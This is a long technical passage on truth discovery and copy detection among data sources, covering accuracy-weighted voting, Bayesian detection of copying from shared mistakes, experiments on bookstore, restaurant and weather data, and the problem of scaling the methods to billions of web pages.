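One way to build in the assumption is to start every source at an accuracy of 0.8. On the bookstore data, Dong and colleagues saw little change when they varied the assumed error rate from 5% to 30%. The latent truth model starts from random true-or-false labels and needs a stronger assumption. Zhao and colleagues give each source imaginary past claims, known as prior counts, and warn that without a strong assumption of high specificity, the model could flip every label and still fit the data well.

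Prior counts also help with sources that have made few claims. Without them, a shop with two listings that both match the consensus would get an accuracy near 1 and a very large vote. If the program adds ten imaginary listings, eight of them right, the estimate becomes 10/12, or 0.83. The same addition only lowers a shop with 190 right out of 200 from 0.95 to 0.94. Prior counts that are too large can outweigh the data. For the book data, Zhao and colleagues set the specificity prior at 1,000 correct omissions and 10 false listings per seller, while the average seller contributed about 55 claims. With a prior this large, a small seller's specificity stays near 0.99 whatever it lists.

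Joglekar and colleagues instead estimate a source's accuracy partly from its characteristics:

A = 1 / (1 + e^−(w + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …))

The f's are features such as a paper's citation count, its year or its study design, or a website's traffic. The program learns how much each feature matters from all the sources together, and w is a correction for the individual source. The program can therefore estimate a new site's accuracy from similar sites before the new site has a record. Combining features with agreement between sources improved the accuracy of the inferred values by up to 50% over earlier methods. Some obvious features, such as a source's size, may mislead, though. One of the largest bookstores in the AbeBooks data, with 1,024 books, had an estimated accuracy of only 0.55.

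A source's accuracy can also vary widely between subjects, which a single estimate would hide. Zhao and colleagues mention a bookseller who is reliable about authors but careless about publishers, and they estimate quality separately for each type of information. Dividing further, for instance by film genre, leaves fewer claims for each estimate. Zhao and colleagues suggest linking the estimates through a shared prior for each source, so that a good record on authors raises the starting estimate for publishers, which the publisher data can then override.

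### When the majority is wrong

When all sources start with equal accuracies, the first round is a plain vote, and every later round builds on its result. Later rounds can correct a few wrong majorities if the sources behind them do badly elsewhere, but sometimes the data don't contain enough information to correct them. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao et al., 2015) includes a table of birthplaces in which Source 2 is right throughout.

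| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

Li and colleagues use this example to show that truth discovery recovers Porbandar and Hawaii where voting fails. The accuracy-vote formula does not do this when all sources start with an accuracy of 0.8 and n = 10. Kenya's probability is 0.97 in the first round, falls to 0.82 in the second as Source 1's estimated accuracy drops, and settles at about 0.71. Sources 2 and 3 finish with identical accuracies because swapping them, and swapping Washington with Obama, leaves the pattern of agreement in the table unchanged. A method that uses only agreement therefore has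 no basis for preferring Source 2. Kenya still wins if Source 2 starts at 0.9, because that advantage shrinks with every round.

One trusted label is enough to break the tie between Source 2 and Source 3, provided they disagree on it. Suppose someone checks Gandhi's birthplace and fixes Porbandar as true. After the first round, Source 2 has an accuracy of 0.82 and Source 3 has 0.65. Hawaii's probability rises to 0.30 in the second round, 0.49 in the third, when it overtakes Kenya, and 0.63 in the fourth. Unlike a head start, the label counts again in every round. Confirming a value on which the sources agree, such as Lincoln's birth in Kentucky, would have credited both equally and left them tied.

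Yin and Tan (2011), in *Semi-supervised truth discovery*, argue for labels because starting from the majority often fails, since copying spreads false values and out-of-date data can outnumber current data. They add that even a very small set of known truths helps a great deal in finding the trustworthy sources. Joglekar and colleagues found that ten labelled examples were sometimes enough to get more than 90% of values right. With labels, a program can skip the iteration and fit the accuracies directly to the labelled items, which avoids settling on a poor solution. The bound on the error then shrinks roughly with the inverse square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes about four times as many. The iteration does better when labels are scarce and many fairly accurate sources cover the same items. By Joglekar and colleagues' measure, if ten independent sources of accuracy 0.7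 vote on a two-way question, the result carries about 0.39 times as much information as a label.

That weighting fails if the sources copy each other. The full table of researchers from the earlier example also includes Site 4, an exact copy of the careless Site 3, and Site 5, a copy of Site 3 with one change. If a program treats all five sites as independent, then after one round it gives Site 1, which has everything right, an accuracy of 0.41, and gives Sites 3 and 4 an accuracy of 0.99. In the next round, Sites 3 and 4 get 6.9 votes each and Site 1 gets 1.9, and later rounds can't correct the errors. Dong and colleagues saw the same effect in simulations where 80% of the sources were copiers. Weighting by accuracy while ignoring copying gave worse results than plain voting.

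Labels fix only part of this problem. Suppose someone confirms that Dewitt works at Microsoft and Halevy at Google. Site 1 now has the highest estimated accuracy, at 0.80 (the true figure is 1.00), followed by Sites 3 and 4 at 0.60 (truly 0.40) and Site 5 at 0.40 (truly 0.20). The estimates are still off because the program wrongly places Carey at BEA, with a probability of about 95%, since the votes of Sites 3, 4 and 5 add up to 7.3 and Site 1 has 3.7. To get Carey right as well, the program has to detect that the three sites are repeating one report.

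## Detecting copying from shared mistakes

A program can detect copying much as a teacher does in a multiple-choice quiz, a comparison that Berti-Equille and colleagues make. Two good pupils will share many right answers without cheating, but they will seldom pick the same wrong ones. Dong and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation in the 2009 paper that also describes the accuracy-weighted vote. The calculation uses only the values that sites publish, so it can detect copying even when sites don't credit their sources.

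### What a shared mistake is worth

Take two sites that each have accuracy A, and an item with one true value and n equally likely false ones. The sites can give the same true value, the same false value, or different values. If they work independently, the probabilities are

same true value: A²

same false value: n × ((1 − A)/n)² = (1 − A)²/n

different values: 1 − A² − (1 − A)²/n

The second line adds up the chance of a coincidence on each of the n false values.

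Now suppose that one site copies the other. The copying rate, c, is the probability that the copier takes a given value from the original site. Otherwise it establishes the value itself. A copied value is true with probability A, like any other value on the original site, so the probabilities become

same true value: cA + (1 − c)A²

same false value: c(1 − A) + (1 − c)(1 − A)²/n

different values: (1 − c) × (1 − A² − (1 − A)²/n)

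With A = 0.8, c = 0.8 and n = 10, the numbers are as follows.

| What the two sites give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 0.640 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| The same false value | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 |
| Different values | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 |

Two independent sites this accurate both give the correct value 64% of the time. Copying raises that to 77%, so a shared correct value favours copying by only 1.2 to 1. Independent sites make the same mistake on one item in 250, while a copier and its original do so on about one in six, so a shared mistake favours copying by about 40 to 1. If the two sites give different values, that favours independence by 5 to 1.

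Dividing the formulas gives the ratios in general:

shared truth: c/A + 1 − c

shared error: cn/(1 − A) + 1 − c

difference: 1 − c

Shared errors are stronger evidence of copying when the sites are otherwise accurate. At an accuracy of 0.95, a shared error favours copying by 160 to 1, while a shared truth favours it by only 1.04 to 1.

To judge a pair of sites, the program multiplies the ratios for all the items that both cover, then multiplies the result by the starting odds of copying. In the five-researcher example, Sites 1 and 2 agree correctly on three employers and differ on two. This gives 1.2³ × 0.2², or about 0.07, which is 14 to 1 against copying even though the sites agree on most items. Sites 3 and 4 share two truths and three errors, which favours copying by about 94,000 to 1. Sites 3 and 5 differ on one entry, but the evidence still favours copying by about 16,000 to 1. If the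 starting probability of copying is 0.2, the value Dong and colleagues used in their experiments, the final probability is about 2% for Sites 1 and 2 and above 99.9% for Sites 3 and 5.

The 40 to 1 ratio assumes ten possible false values. A yes-or-no claim has only one, so two independent sites that are both mistaken must agree. With n = 1, a shared error favours copying by only 4.2 to 1, and one claim on which the sites differ more than cancels it. Three shared errors favour copying by 74 to 1, compared with about 65,000 to 1 when there are ten false values. A program that checks whether shops are open or drugs are effective therefore needs many more shared mistakes to detect copying than one that compares birthplaces.

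Popular misconceptions weaken the evidence in a similar way. Suppose half of all mistaken sites give one particular wrong birthplace, and the rest are split evenly among nine others. Sharing the popular error favours copying by about 8 to 1, and sharing one of the rarer errors by about 72 to 1. An extension by Dong and colleagues roughly allows for this by using the estimated probability that each value is true, instead of classing it as true or false. A false value that many sites repeat gets a fairly high probability, so sharing it counts for less.

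### Discounting the copiers' votes

Once a program has these probabilities, it can reduce the copiers' votes. It takes the sites that gave the same value one at a time. The first site keeps its full accuracy vote, ln(nA/(1 − A)). Each later site keeps a fraction of its vote:

fraction kept = the product of (1 − c × P(the two sites are dependent)) over all sites already counted

This is the probability that the site established the value without copying it from any of the sites before it.

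Suppose three sites with an accuracy of 0.6 list the engineer's birthplace as Geneva, and one with an accuracy of 0.9 lists it as Lyon. With n = 10, the three weaker sites have 2.7 votes each, or 8.1 together, and the more accurate site has 4.5. The program therefore gives Geneva a probability of 0.97. Now suppose the program gives a probability of 1 to the three sites depending on each other, and c is 0.8. The first site's vote counts in full, the second's is multiplied by 1 − c, or 0.2, and the third's by 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Together they have 2.7 × 1.24, or 3.4 votes, so the program gives Lyon a probability of 0.70.

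The copiers keep part of their vote because a site with a copying rate of 0.8 still researches one value in five. If c were 1, they would keep none of it, and the three sites would count as a single report, as under a count-once rule. The third site's factor of 0.04 is a little too low if it copied only from the first. It should then keep 0.2 of its vote, like the second, which would bring Geneva's total to 3.8 and still leave Lyon ahead.

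This one-at-a-time count is a shortcut. An exact calculation would consider every possible pattern of who copied whom, and there are already 25 patterns for three sites. In an example where each pair has a 0.4 probability of dependence, Dong and colleagues got 2.08 votes from the exact count and 2.14 from the shortcut. They also proved that the shortcut always gives between 1 and 1.5 times the exact count.

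### Finding copiers, true values and accuracies together

To recognise a shared mistake, the program has to know which values are mistakes, and to know that, it has to discount the copies. Dong and colleagues deal with this by adding copy detection to the loop that estimates accuracies and true values:

1. Give every source the same accuracy and every value the same probability.
2. Calculate the probability of copying for each pair of sources.
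3. Add up the discounted votes and convert them into a probability for each value.
4. Set each source's accuracy to the mean probability of the values it gave.
5. Return to step 2 until the accuracies settle.

On the first pass through the five sites, the program cannot tell whether shared values are right or wrong, so it allows for both. It gives Sites 3, 4 and 5 a 0.99 probability of depending on each other, but it also gives Sites 1 and 2 a probability of 0.87. That is a poor estimate, but it is good enough to put Google just ahead of the University of Washington as Halevy's employer, by 2.1 votes to 2.0. Later rounds separate the sites. The table shows the estimated accuracies and the votes for Carey's employer, the item that two confirmed labels had failed to correct.

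| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 11 | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for UC Irvine (Site 1) | 1.61 | 1.68 | 2.12 | 2.51 | 4.73 | |
| Votes for AT&T (Site 2) | 1.61 | 1.30 | 1.47 | 1.68 | 2.08 | |
| Votes for BEA (Sites 3, 4 and 5) | 2.00 | 2.12 | 2.24 | 2.14 | 1.47 | |
| Accuracy of Site 1 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy of Site 2 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
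| Accuracy of Sites 3 and 4 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy of Site 5 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Without any labels, the program places Carey correctly from the fourth round on. A simpler version that discounts copies but treats all sites as equally accurate gets the other four researchers right but wrongly leaves Carey at BEA.

Dong and colleagues stress that the program must look for copying from the first round. If it starts with an ordinary vote, it treats the repeated values as true. Sites 3 and 4 then appear to share five true values and no errors, which favours copying by only 2.5 to 1 instead of 94,000 to 1, so the program misses the copying.

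The loop also doesn't always settle, because a change in the accepted values can reverse the apparent direction of copying, which changes the accepted values again. The program stops when it detects such a cycle. In a simulation with ten independent sources and nine copiers of one of them, Dong and colleagues found that the program accepted the copied values when the sources were wrong 90% of the time. It detected the copying, but the independent sources agreed so rarely that even the heavily discounted copies outweighed them. Assuming a copying rate far below the real one also made the results worse, although re-estimating the rate in each round mostly fixed this.

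### The bookstore experiment

The main test on real data used the same bookstore listings as before, which cover 1,263 computer-science books. Even after the researchers standardized the names, a book had four different author lists on average, and one had 23. They set the copying rate at 0.8, the error rate at 0.2 and n at 100, and found that other reasonable settings changed the results little.

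On the 100 books whose covers the researchers had checked, plain voting found the right authors for 71, accuracy weighting alone for 79, and discounting copies without accuracy weighting for 83. Using both found 87, and also letting similar author lists support each other found 89. The researchers also looked up the 143 books in the whole collection on which plain voting and the combined method disagreed. The combined method was right about 119, plain voting about 15, and neither about 9.

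The program judged 508 pairs of stores likely to be dependent. Ten stores each appeared to have more than ten copiers. These ten were large, with an average of 460 books compared with 28 for all stores. But being copied a lot is evidently no sign of quality, since a vote among these ten alone got only 58% of the author lists right.

The covers show who wrote the books but not which stores copied. Nobody established the copying independently, so some of the 508 pairs may be false alarms. The most common error in the lists chosen by plain voting was a missing author, and two stores might both drop the second author because they follow the same cataloguing habit. With n at 100, the program would count each such coincidence as 400-to-1 evidence of copying. This may not matter much for finding the authors, since stores with the same bad habit also make their errors together and should be discounted,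 but it would matter for accusing a store of plagiarism.

The combined method took about three minutes, compared with a fifth of a second for plain voting. Li, Dong and colleagues report in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that looking for copies can make truth finding ten to a hundred times slower.

### What the model assumes

The first assumption is that the data are structured. The program must be able to identify when two sites describe the same item and whether their values match. Berti-Equille and colleagues point out that "Luna Dong" is another way of writing "Xin Dong", while "Xing Dong" is a mistake, and a program may not be able to distinguish the two cases. If it treats an unusual but correct form of a name as an error, two accurate sites that both use it will look like copiers.

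The sites must also cover many of the same items. Less than 1% of bookstore pairs (2,916 of about 385,000) had at least ten books in common. Two small sites could copy each other exactly and still share too few mistakes for anyone to detect it.

The program multiplies the ratios as if each item were a separate piece of evidence. If two sites both import a faulty file with fifty wrong entries, it counts fifty coincidences when there was one event. It correctly concludes that the sites are dependent, since both rely on the same file, but with far too much confidence. It also treats the copying between one pair of sites as independent of the copying between another. Dong and colleagues ran simulations that broke these assumptions, with repeated values, chains of copiers, hidden originals, sites that copied from each other, and copiers that worked in pairs. With 50 or more sources the results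 didn't change, and with 25 the share of correct values moved by at most 0.02. These results are reassuring, but none of the simulated copiers tried to hide their copying.

Finally, this kind of detection works only if copiers keep the errors they copy. If a copier corrects the mistakes and leaves the rest alone, only shared truths and a few differences remain. At an accuracy of 0.8, about twenty shared truths are as strong a sign of copying as one shared error, and one difference cancels about nine shared truths. An honest editor who checks everything will therefore look independent, which is probably fair, since the checking adds evidence. A coordinated seeder can exploit the same gap by making sure its sites don't share errors.

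### Which site copied the other

The ratios so far assume that both sites are equally accurate, and in that case nothing shows which one is the copier. If their accuracy differs, the ratios use the copier's, which helps identify the copier. Copied material should be about as accurate as the site it came from.

Suppose two sites with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 share ten values. If nine of the ten are true, the evidence favours the less accurate site as the copier by about 5 to 1. If only six are true, it favours the more accurate site as the copier by about 32 to 1, because a site that is right 90% of the time is unlikely to make four of the other site's mistakes independently.

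The clue turned out to be weak. *Global Detection of Complex Copying Relationships Between Sources* (Dong, Berti-Equille and colleagues, 2010) added chains of artificial copiers to the bookstore data. The 2009 model found every direct link but got the direction right for only 18% of them.

The 2010 method adds evidence from the way sites present their data. In one example, a catalogue lists one author as "Loshin, Peter" and another as "Jonathan Lazar". A cataloguer would normally stick to one style, so the mixture suggests that the entries came from two other catalogues, each with its own style. "Peter" is also an error for "Pete", and the same error appears in the catalogue that entry came from. The method also considers which items the sites list, because two sites listing the same obscure books is stronger evidence of copying than two sites listing the same bestsellers.

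The method also checks whether the shared values occur together. For example, two sites might each have a record of four details for the same five books, and agree on 12 of the 20 details. If the program treats each detail separately, the evidence is about 14 to 1 against copying, however the 12 matches are arranged. But if the matches make up three complete records, and the other two records differ in every detail, it looks as if someone copied three records whole. When the program allows for copying by record, matches arranged this way favour copying by 188 to 1, while 12 matches scattered over all five books favour it by only 1.4 to 1.

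With these additions, the program found 76% of the planted links in the right direction when the copiers formed a chain, and 94% when they all copied one original.

### Evidence from update histories

A copier has to publish after the original, but a site that is always second may simply be slow, so dates alone don't settle which site copied the other. In *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava try to tell slow sites from copiers by using the whole history of each site's changes.

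They replace the single measure of accuracy with three. Coverage is the share of real changes a site records, exactness reflects how rarely it changes an entry to something false, and freshness reflects how quickly it records a change. A late update that matches another site's is weak evidence of copying if the site is usually late. It is stronger evidence if the site normally misses most changes but caught the same ones as the other site at about the same time, if both made the same mistake, or if the value was already out of date when the second site adopted it.

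The last of these can be strong evidence of copying. In the paper's invented example, the researcher Halevy moves from the University of Washington to Google in 2005. One site records the move that year but changes the entry back to Washington in 2007, a year after another site posted Washington. A program that copies another site's recent changes would do this, whereas someone following Halevy's career would not.

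The calculation uses a hidden Markov model, a standard tool for inferring a sequence of unseen states from visible events. For two sites there are five states: the sites are independent, or one of the two is a copier that is either copying or not copying at the moment. The model assumes that a copier usually remains a copier, so it can keep treating a site as a copier through periods when the site isn't copying. In the example, for 2003 and 2007, when the site that went back to Washington did copy, the model gives it a probability of copying of about 1. For every other year, the probability is at most 0.43.

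For a test on real data, the researchers collected restaurant listings for Manhattan from 12 websites, once a week for eight weeks in early 2009. They phoned all 467 restaurants that at least one site had dropped and found that 280 had really closed. Using only the three quality measures, the program was right about 83% of the restaurants it labeled closed, and it found 88% of the closures. Adding copy detection made very little difference in this test, changing these figures to 86% and 87%. The program flagged 12 of the 66 pairs of sites for copying. There was some circumstantial support for this, since one of the suspected copiers, FoodBuzz, had added restaurants after they closed.

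Histories seem most useful when a site can be wrong in only one way. In simulations where a site could only list an item or leave it out, detecting copying from the latest data alone scored 0.25 on a scale where 1 means finding every copier with no false alarms. With histories, the program identified more than 95% of copiers, as long as the original site recorded a reasonable share of changes. It was weakest on pairs of sites that had both copied a third site, though in 88% of these cases it correctly judged that neither had copied the other.

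### Indirect copying and hidden originals

Two sites with the same errors may both have copied a third, or one may have copied the third through the other. The program looks at each pair separately, so it reports copying in all these cases. Counting the shared values doesn't help much in telling these cases apart, as Dong and colleagues show with three small sites. In each version of their example, Site 1 shares 50 values with Site 2 and 50 with Site 3, and Sites 2 and 3 share 30. If those 30 are also on Site 1, Sites 2 and 3 could both have copied them from there without any link between the two, but if they aren't, Sites 2 and 3 must be linked.

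The 2010 method applies this reasoning to the whole network. It first picks the copying links that would explain the most about the other links. It then reassesses how surprising each remaining pair's shared values are given the links already picked, and removes the pair if those values no longer suggest copying.

The researchers tested this on 18 weather websites, which they sampled about every 45 minutes for a day. Of the 14 copying links on their list, the 2009 model found 6 and raised 6 false alarms. The improved pairwise method found 12, with 26 false alarms. The global step removed 23 of those false alarms but also removed one real link. The list itself is somewhat uncertain, because the websites' own statements or code supported only five of the links. The researchers inferred the other nine, partly from how much data the sites shared. On the bookstore data, the global step reduced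 the number of suspected pairs from 1,553 to 465.

Whether the copying was direct matters less for discounting votes. If two sites both copied a third, each should keep 0.2 of a vote. The pairwise method lowers one of them to 0.04, but both sites lose most of their weight either way. The original source doesn't have to be in the data. Two of the weather services that others drew on were missing, but sites that repeat a missing source's errors still share those errors with each other, and the first one counted can stand in for the source.

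This partly solves the problem of the two newspapers that write up the same press release. If an agency's releases are sometimes wrong, the papers that rely on them will share mistakes, and the program can discount their agreement on the next story. It can't do this if the agency has been right every time so far, or if the two outlets have never covered the same stories before.

### Correlation without copying

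Sources can also make the same mistakes because they work in the same way. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2015) studies this in extractors, programs that pull facts out of web pages. Two extractors with similar rules will misread the same sentence even if neither copies the other.

Their method calculates the share of true claims that every source in a group gives and divides it by the share of false claims that they all give, without determining why the sources agree. Suppose each of three sources gives 30% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. When all three give the same claim, the factor by which its odds of being true rise depends on how the sources are related.

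| Relation between the three sources | Calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | (0.3/0.1)³ | 27 |
| Exact copies of each other | 0.3/0.1 | 3 |
| Same true claims, separate mistakes | 0.3/0.1³ | 300 |
| Same mistakes, separate true claims | 0.3³/0.1 | 0.27 |

The third row describes sources that all find the same easy facts but make different mistakes. Their agreement is worth much more than that of independent sources, and a program that mistook the overlap for copying would discard that evidence. The last row shows the opposite case, in which the odds of the claim fall when all three sources give it.

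Correlation can also be negative. One extractor may read the fact boxes on Wikipedia pages and another the running text, so they seldom report the same thing. If three such sources cover different material and only one gives a claim, its absence from the other two is not evidence against it, and the factor stays at 3. A program that assumed independence would lower the factor to 1.8. Berti-Equille and colleagues describe a more hostile case, in which a film reviewer always gives the opposite of another reviewer's rating and so cancels that reviewer's vote.

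Pochampally and colleagues illustrate the method with ten claims that five extractors took from Barack Obama's Wikipedia page. Four of the five reported that Obama was "administered by" John G. Roberts, presumably a garbled account of the oath of office. If the extractors were independent, the claim would have a probability of 0.62. But three of the four use similar rules, and allowing for that lowers the probability to 0.37, so the program correctly rejects the claim. The example makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the rates come from the same ten claims it then judges. The method also did better than earlier ones on three real datasets.

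Its drawback is that it needs two rates for every possible group of sources, which means 62 rates for five sources and more than two million for twenty. The researchers estimate these rates from claims whose truth they already know. A rough approximation uses only the rates for each source, for all the sources together, and for each group that leaves out only one source. This reduces the number of rates for twenty sources to 82 but makes the results less accurate.

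## Running copy detection on very many sources

The 2009 copy-detection program compares every pair of sources on every item that both cover, and repeats this in each round. S sources form S(S − 1)/2 pairs, so ten times as many sources make about a hundred times as many pairs. The table assumes that each pair shares 100 items, that the estimates settle after five rounds, and that a computer compares ten million items a second. It also allows 8 bytes of memory per pair for two running scores, one for each direction of copying.

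| Sources | Pairs | Comparisons | Time on one computer | Memory for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 250 million | 25 seconds | 4 megabytes |
| 1 million | 500 billion | 250 trillion | 289 days | 4 terabytes |
| 10 million | 50 trillion | 25 quadrillion | 79 years | 400 terabytes |

Measured running times grow in the same way. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) reports that three versions of the 2009 program each took more than an hour and a half on 10,000 sources and 1,000 items, while the fastest methods, which ignore copying, took less than 16 seconds. With 10,000 sources and 10,000 items, the data did not fit in the computer's memory.

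*Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) estimates that copy detection makes truth finding ten to a hundred times slower. On data from 55 stock-price websites, an accuracy-weighted method took less than 10 seconds without copy detection and 855 seconds with it. On a smaller set of flight data, it took 17 seconds with copy detection and got 94% of the results right, compared with 86% for plain voting. On the stock data, the method with copy detection was slightly less accurate than voting (89% against 91%). The program treated numbers very close to the true one as errors, so it mistook many sites that shared them for copiers.

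### Starting from the values

In *Scaling up Copy Detection*, Li and colleagues start from the values instead of pairs of sources. Their program builds an inverted index, which lists the sources that give each value and omits values that only one source gives. Their example has ten sources, numbered 0 to 9, and covers the capitals of five US states. Part of the index looks like this:

| Capital | Probability of being true | Score | Sources |
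|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona: Tempe | 0.02 | 4.59 | 5, 6 |
| New Jersey: Atlantic | 0.01 | 4.12 | 2, 3, 4 |
| New York: New York | 0.02 | 4.05 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Arizona: Phoenix | 0.95 | 1.62 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Florida: Orlando | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1, 4, 5, 9 |
| New York: Albany | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0, 1, 5 |
| Texas: Austin | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0, 1, 5, 9 |

The score is the logarithm of the strongest evidence of copying that any two of the listed sources could provide by sharing the value. Atlantic's 4.12 corresponds to about 62 to 1, and Albany's 0.43 to about 1.5 to 1. (Florida's capital is actually Tallahassee, but none of the ten sources lists it. Orlando therefore gets a high probability, and sharing it counts for little.)

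The program works down the index from the highest score. Two sources that never appear in the same entry share no values, so it doesn't examine them. It also skips pairs whose shared values give only weak evidence of copying. In the example, each pair starts with a 0.2 probability of copying, or odds of 1 to 4, so it needs a score of 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, to reach even odds. The scores for Albany and Austin add up to 0.86, so a pair that shares nothing else cannot reach 1.39. Skipping these pairs leaves 26 of the 45 and reduces the number of calculations from 366 to 154. The program still reaches the same decisions as the full comparison.

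### Stopping early, reusing scores and sampling

The program checks the values that give the strongest evidence of copying first, so it can often reach a conclusion before checking the rest. Sources 2 and 3 both cover all five states. Sharing Atlantic adds 3.89 to their score and sharing New York adds 3.86, which brings it to 7.75. Each item on which they differ would subtract 1.6, so even if they differed on the other three states, their score would be 2.95. The program stops there because 2.95 is above 2.08, the threshold for concluding that there is copying. It concludes that there is no copying between a pair when even the strongest remaining evidence could not raise their score to 1.39.

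Keeping track of these limits also takes time. The simplest version of early stopping was slower than using the index alone on three of the four datasets Li and colleagues tried. They therefore made the program check the limits only when a decision might be near, and skip the checks entirely for pairs with 16 or fewer items in common.

From the third round on, the program also updates its old scores instead of starting again, because the probabilities change a lot in the first two rounds but little after that. In the example, it wrongly flagged Sources 0 and 1, both 99% accurate, as copiers in the second round, because the first round had given Albany a probability of only 0.07. When that rose to 0.77, sharing Albany became weak evidence of copying and the program cleared the pair. Few decisions are this sensitive, and between 86% and 99% of pairs needed only one quick pass, in which the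 program recalculates the values whose scores changed a lot and makes a cautious allowance for the rest.

Finally, the program can check only a sample of the items. Li and colleagues used 1% of the items in their largest stock dataset and 10% in the others. A uniform random sample left too few books from small bookstores to judge, and the program found only 17% of the copying pairs that the full comparison had found. So they kept at least four items from every source, or all of them if it had fewer.

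### Speed and accuracy

Tests of the program used listings from the bookstore site AbeBooks and data from 55 stock websites, and ran on a single desktop computer. Each row shows the times with one more method added to those in the rows above.

| | Computer-science books | All books | Stocks, one day | Stocks, two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 894 | 3,182 | 55 | 55 |
| Items | 2,528 | 147,431 | 16,000 | 160,000 |
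| Full comparison (seconds) | 321 | 11,536 | 306 | 3,408 |
| Index | 1.6 | 47.7 | 25.0 | 573 |
| Early stopping | 1.2 | 47.2 | 15.8 | 443 |
| Reused scores | 0.4 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 127 |
| Sampling | 0.3 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Together, the methods made copy detection about 400 to 3,000 times faster. The index alone made it at least 200 times faster on the books but only 6 to 12 times faster on the stocks. On average, 95.6% of bookstore pairs had no item in common, whereas most stock sites covered more than half the items, so nearly every pair shared at least one. Sampling helped most on the stocks. It saved little on the computer-science books, where the minimum of four items per store forced the program to keep 49% of the items.

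The loss of accuracy was small. Without sampling, the fast program found 97.5% of the bookstore pairs that the full comparison had flagged, and 98.5% of the pairs it flagged were also in the full comparison's results. With sampling, these figures fell to 84% and 93%. On the one-day stock data, both figures stayed above 92% even with sampling. Author lists were correct for 89% of the 100 checked books in every case. The percentages for pairs measure agreement with the full comparison, not with an independent record of who copied whom.

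### Which savings survive on the open web

The web is much larger than these datasets. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a public collection of 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. Those domains form about 550 trillion pairs.

The index should help even more with websites than with the bookstores, because most pairs of sites never mention the same item. But well-known facts produce a huge number of pairs. If a million sites give Barack Obama's nationality as American, that entry alone contains 500 billion. The program can set aside its weakest entries only while their scores add up to less than 1.39, and the combined scores of thousands of well-known facts could easily exceed that.

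Reusing scores should also still work, since it saved 83% of the remaining time on the full book data. Early stopping saved only about 1% there because it needs pairs of sources with many items in common. Sampling has the same weakness, so it could help with large websites but not with pages that yield only a few facts. In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google extracted 2.8 billion facts from more than two billion web pages, and 74% of the pages yielded fewer than five. They left copy detection out of their program and wrote that scaling it up to billions of web sources "remains an open problem".

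Memory and computing time are probably the easier part of that problem. The program needs to store scores only for the pairs it finds in the index. If each of ten million sites shared telling values with 1,000 others, there would be five billion such pairs, and their scores would fit on a single server, taking up 40 gigabytes instead of 400 terabytes. Developers can also divide the calculations among many machines, which Li and colleagues suggested but did not try.

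The evidence needed to show that one source in a pair copies from the other grows with the number of sources, and more hardware can't make up for a lack of shared claims. Suppose each of ten million sites copies from ten others. That makes 100 million copying pairs out of 50 trillion, so the odds that a random pair involves copying start at about 1 to 500,000 instead of 1 to 4. If each shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by 40, as in the earlier example, three shared mistakes raise the probability of copying to only 11%, and a fourth raises it to 84%. Many sites don't make enough claims to provide that much evidence. In the Google data, only 5.6 million of 26 million websites had at least five facts that the program judged to be correctly extracted.

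Keeping the starting probability at 0.2 would produce far more detections, but many would be false. A single shared mistake would be enough to flag a pair, and among trillions of pairs, many independent sites will make the same mistake by chance. The lower starting probability also reduces computation, because a pair needs a score of 13.1 to reach even odds, so the program can skip many more pairs.

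### A cheaper arrangement

A developer can avoid most of the computation by first grouping related sites, then using a quick test to find candidate pairs, and running the Bayesian test only on those pairs.

The simplest way to group sites is by registered domain, so that a newspaper's sport and weather subdomains count as one source. Common Crawl does this with a public list of the endings under which people register names, such as "co.uk". In the August collection, 40.2 million hosts belonged to 33.1 million domains, so this removes only about a third of the pairs. Grouping by owner could remove more. *Leveraging Google's Publisher-specific IDs to Detect Website Administration* (2022) links websites that contain the same advertising or analytics identifier, and can connect sites run by different subsidiaries of one company. The method covers only Google's services, and it might group unrelated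 publishers together if one agency manages their advertising.

Grouping sources also pools their claims, which helps when data is sparse. Dong and colleagues did something similar at Google by merging small pages from the same website before estimating their accuracy. But common ownership doesn't prove copying. Two local papers in the same chain may employ separate reporters, and merging them would throw away real corroboration.

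A developer could choose as candidates the pairs of sources that share a rare value, meaning one that at most 50 sources give. Even if there were 100 million such values with five sources each, they would produce no more than a billion pairs, compared with 50 trillion possible pairs among ten million sources. Near-identical text can supply more candidates. Developers who remove duplicates from training data already hash documents into buckets and compare only those in the same bucket, as *SEDD* (2025) and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describe. *PUFFER* (2026) keeps such an index between data releases, so developers can check new documents against it without comparing the old ones again.

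Once a pair of sources is a candidate, the Bayesian test should use every item that both sources cover, including items where they disagree or where they give a value that many other sources also give. Otherwise the test would use only the evidence that made the pair look suspicious.

Under the limit of 50 sources, a false claim that has spread to thousands of sites no longer counts as rare, so it can't make any of them candidates for testing, even though these copies most need a discount. The program will find such sites only if they also share a rarer value or near-identical text. The developer should leave untested pairs at their low starting probability of copying rather than record them as independent.

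### Twenty documents or a whole corpus

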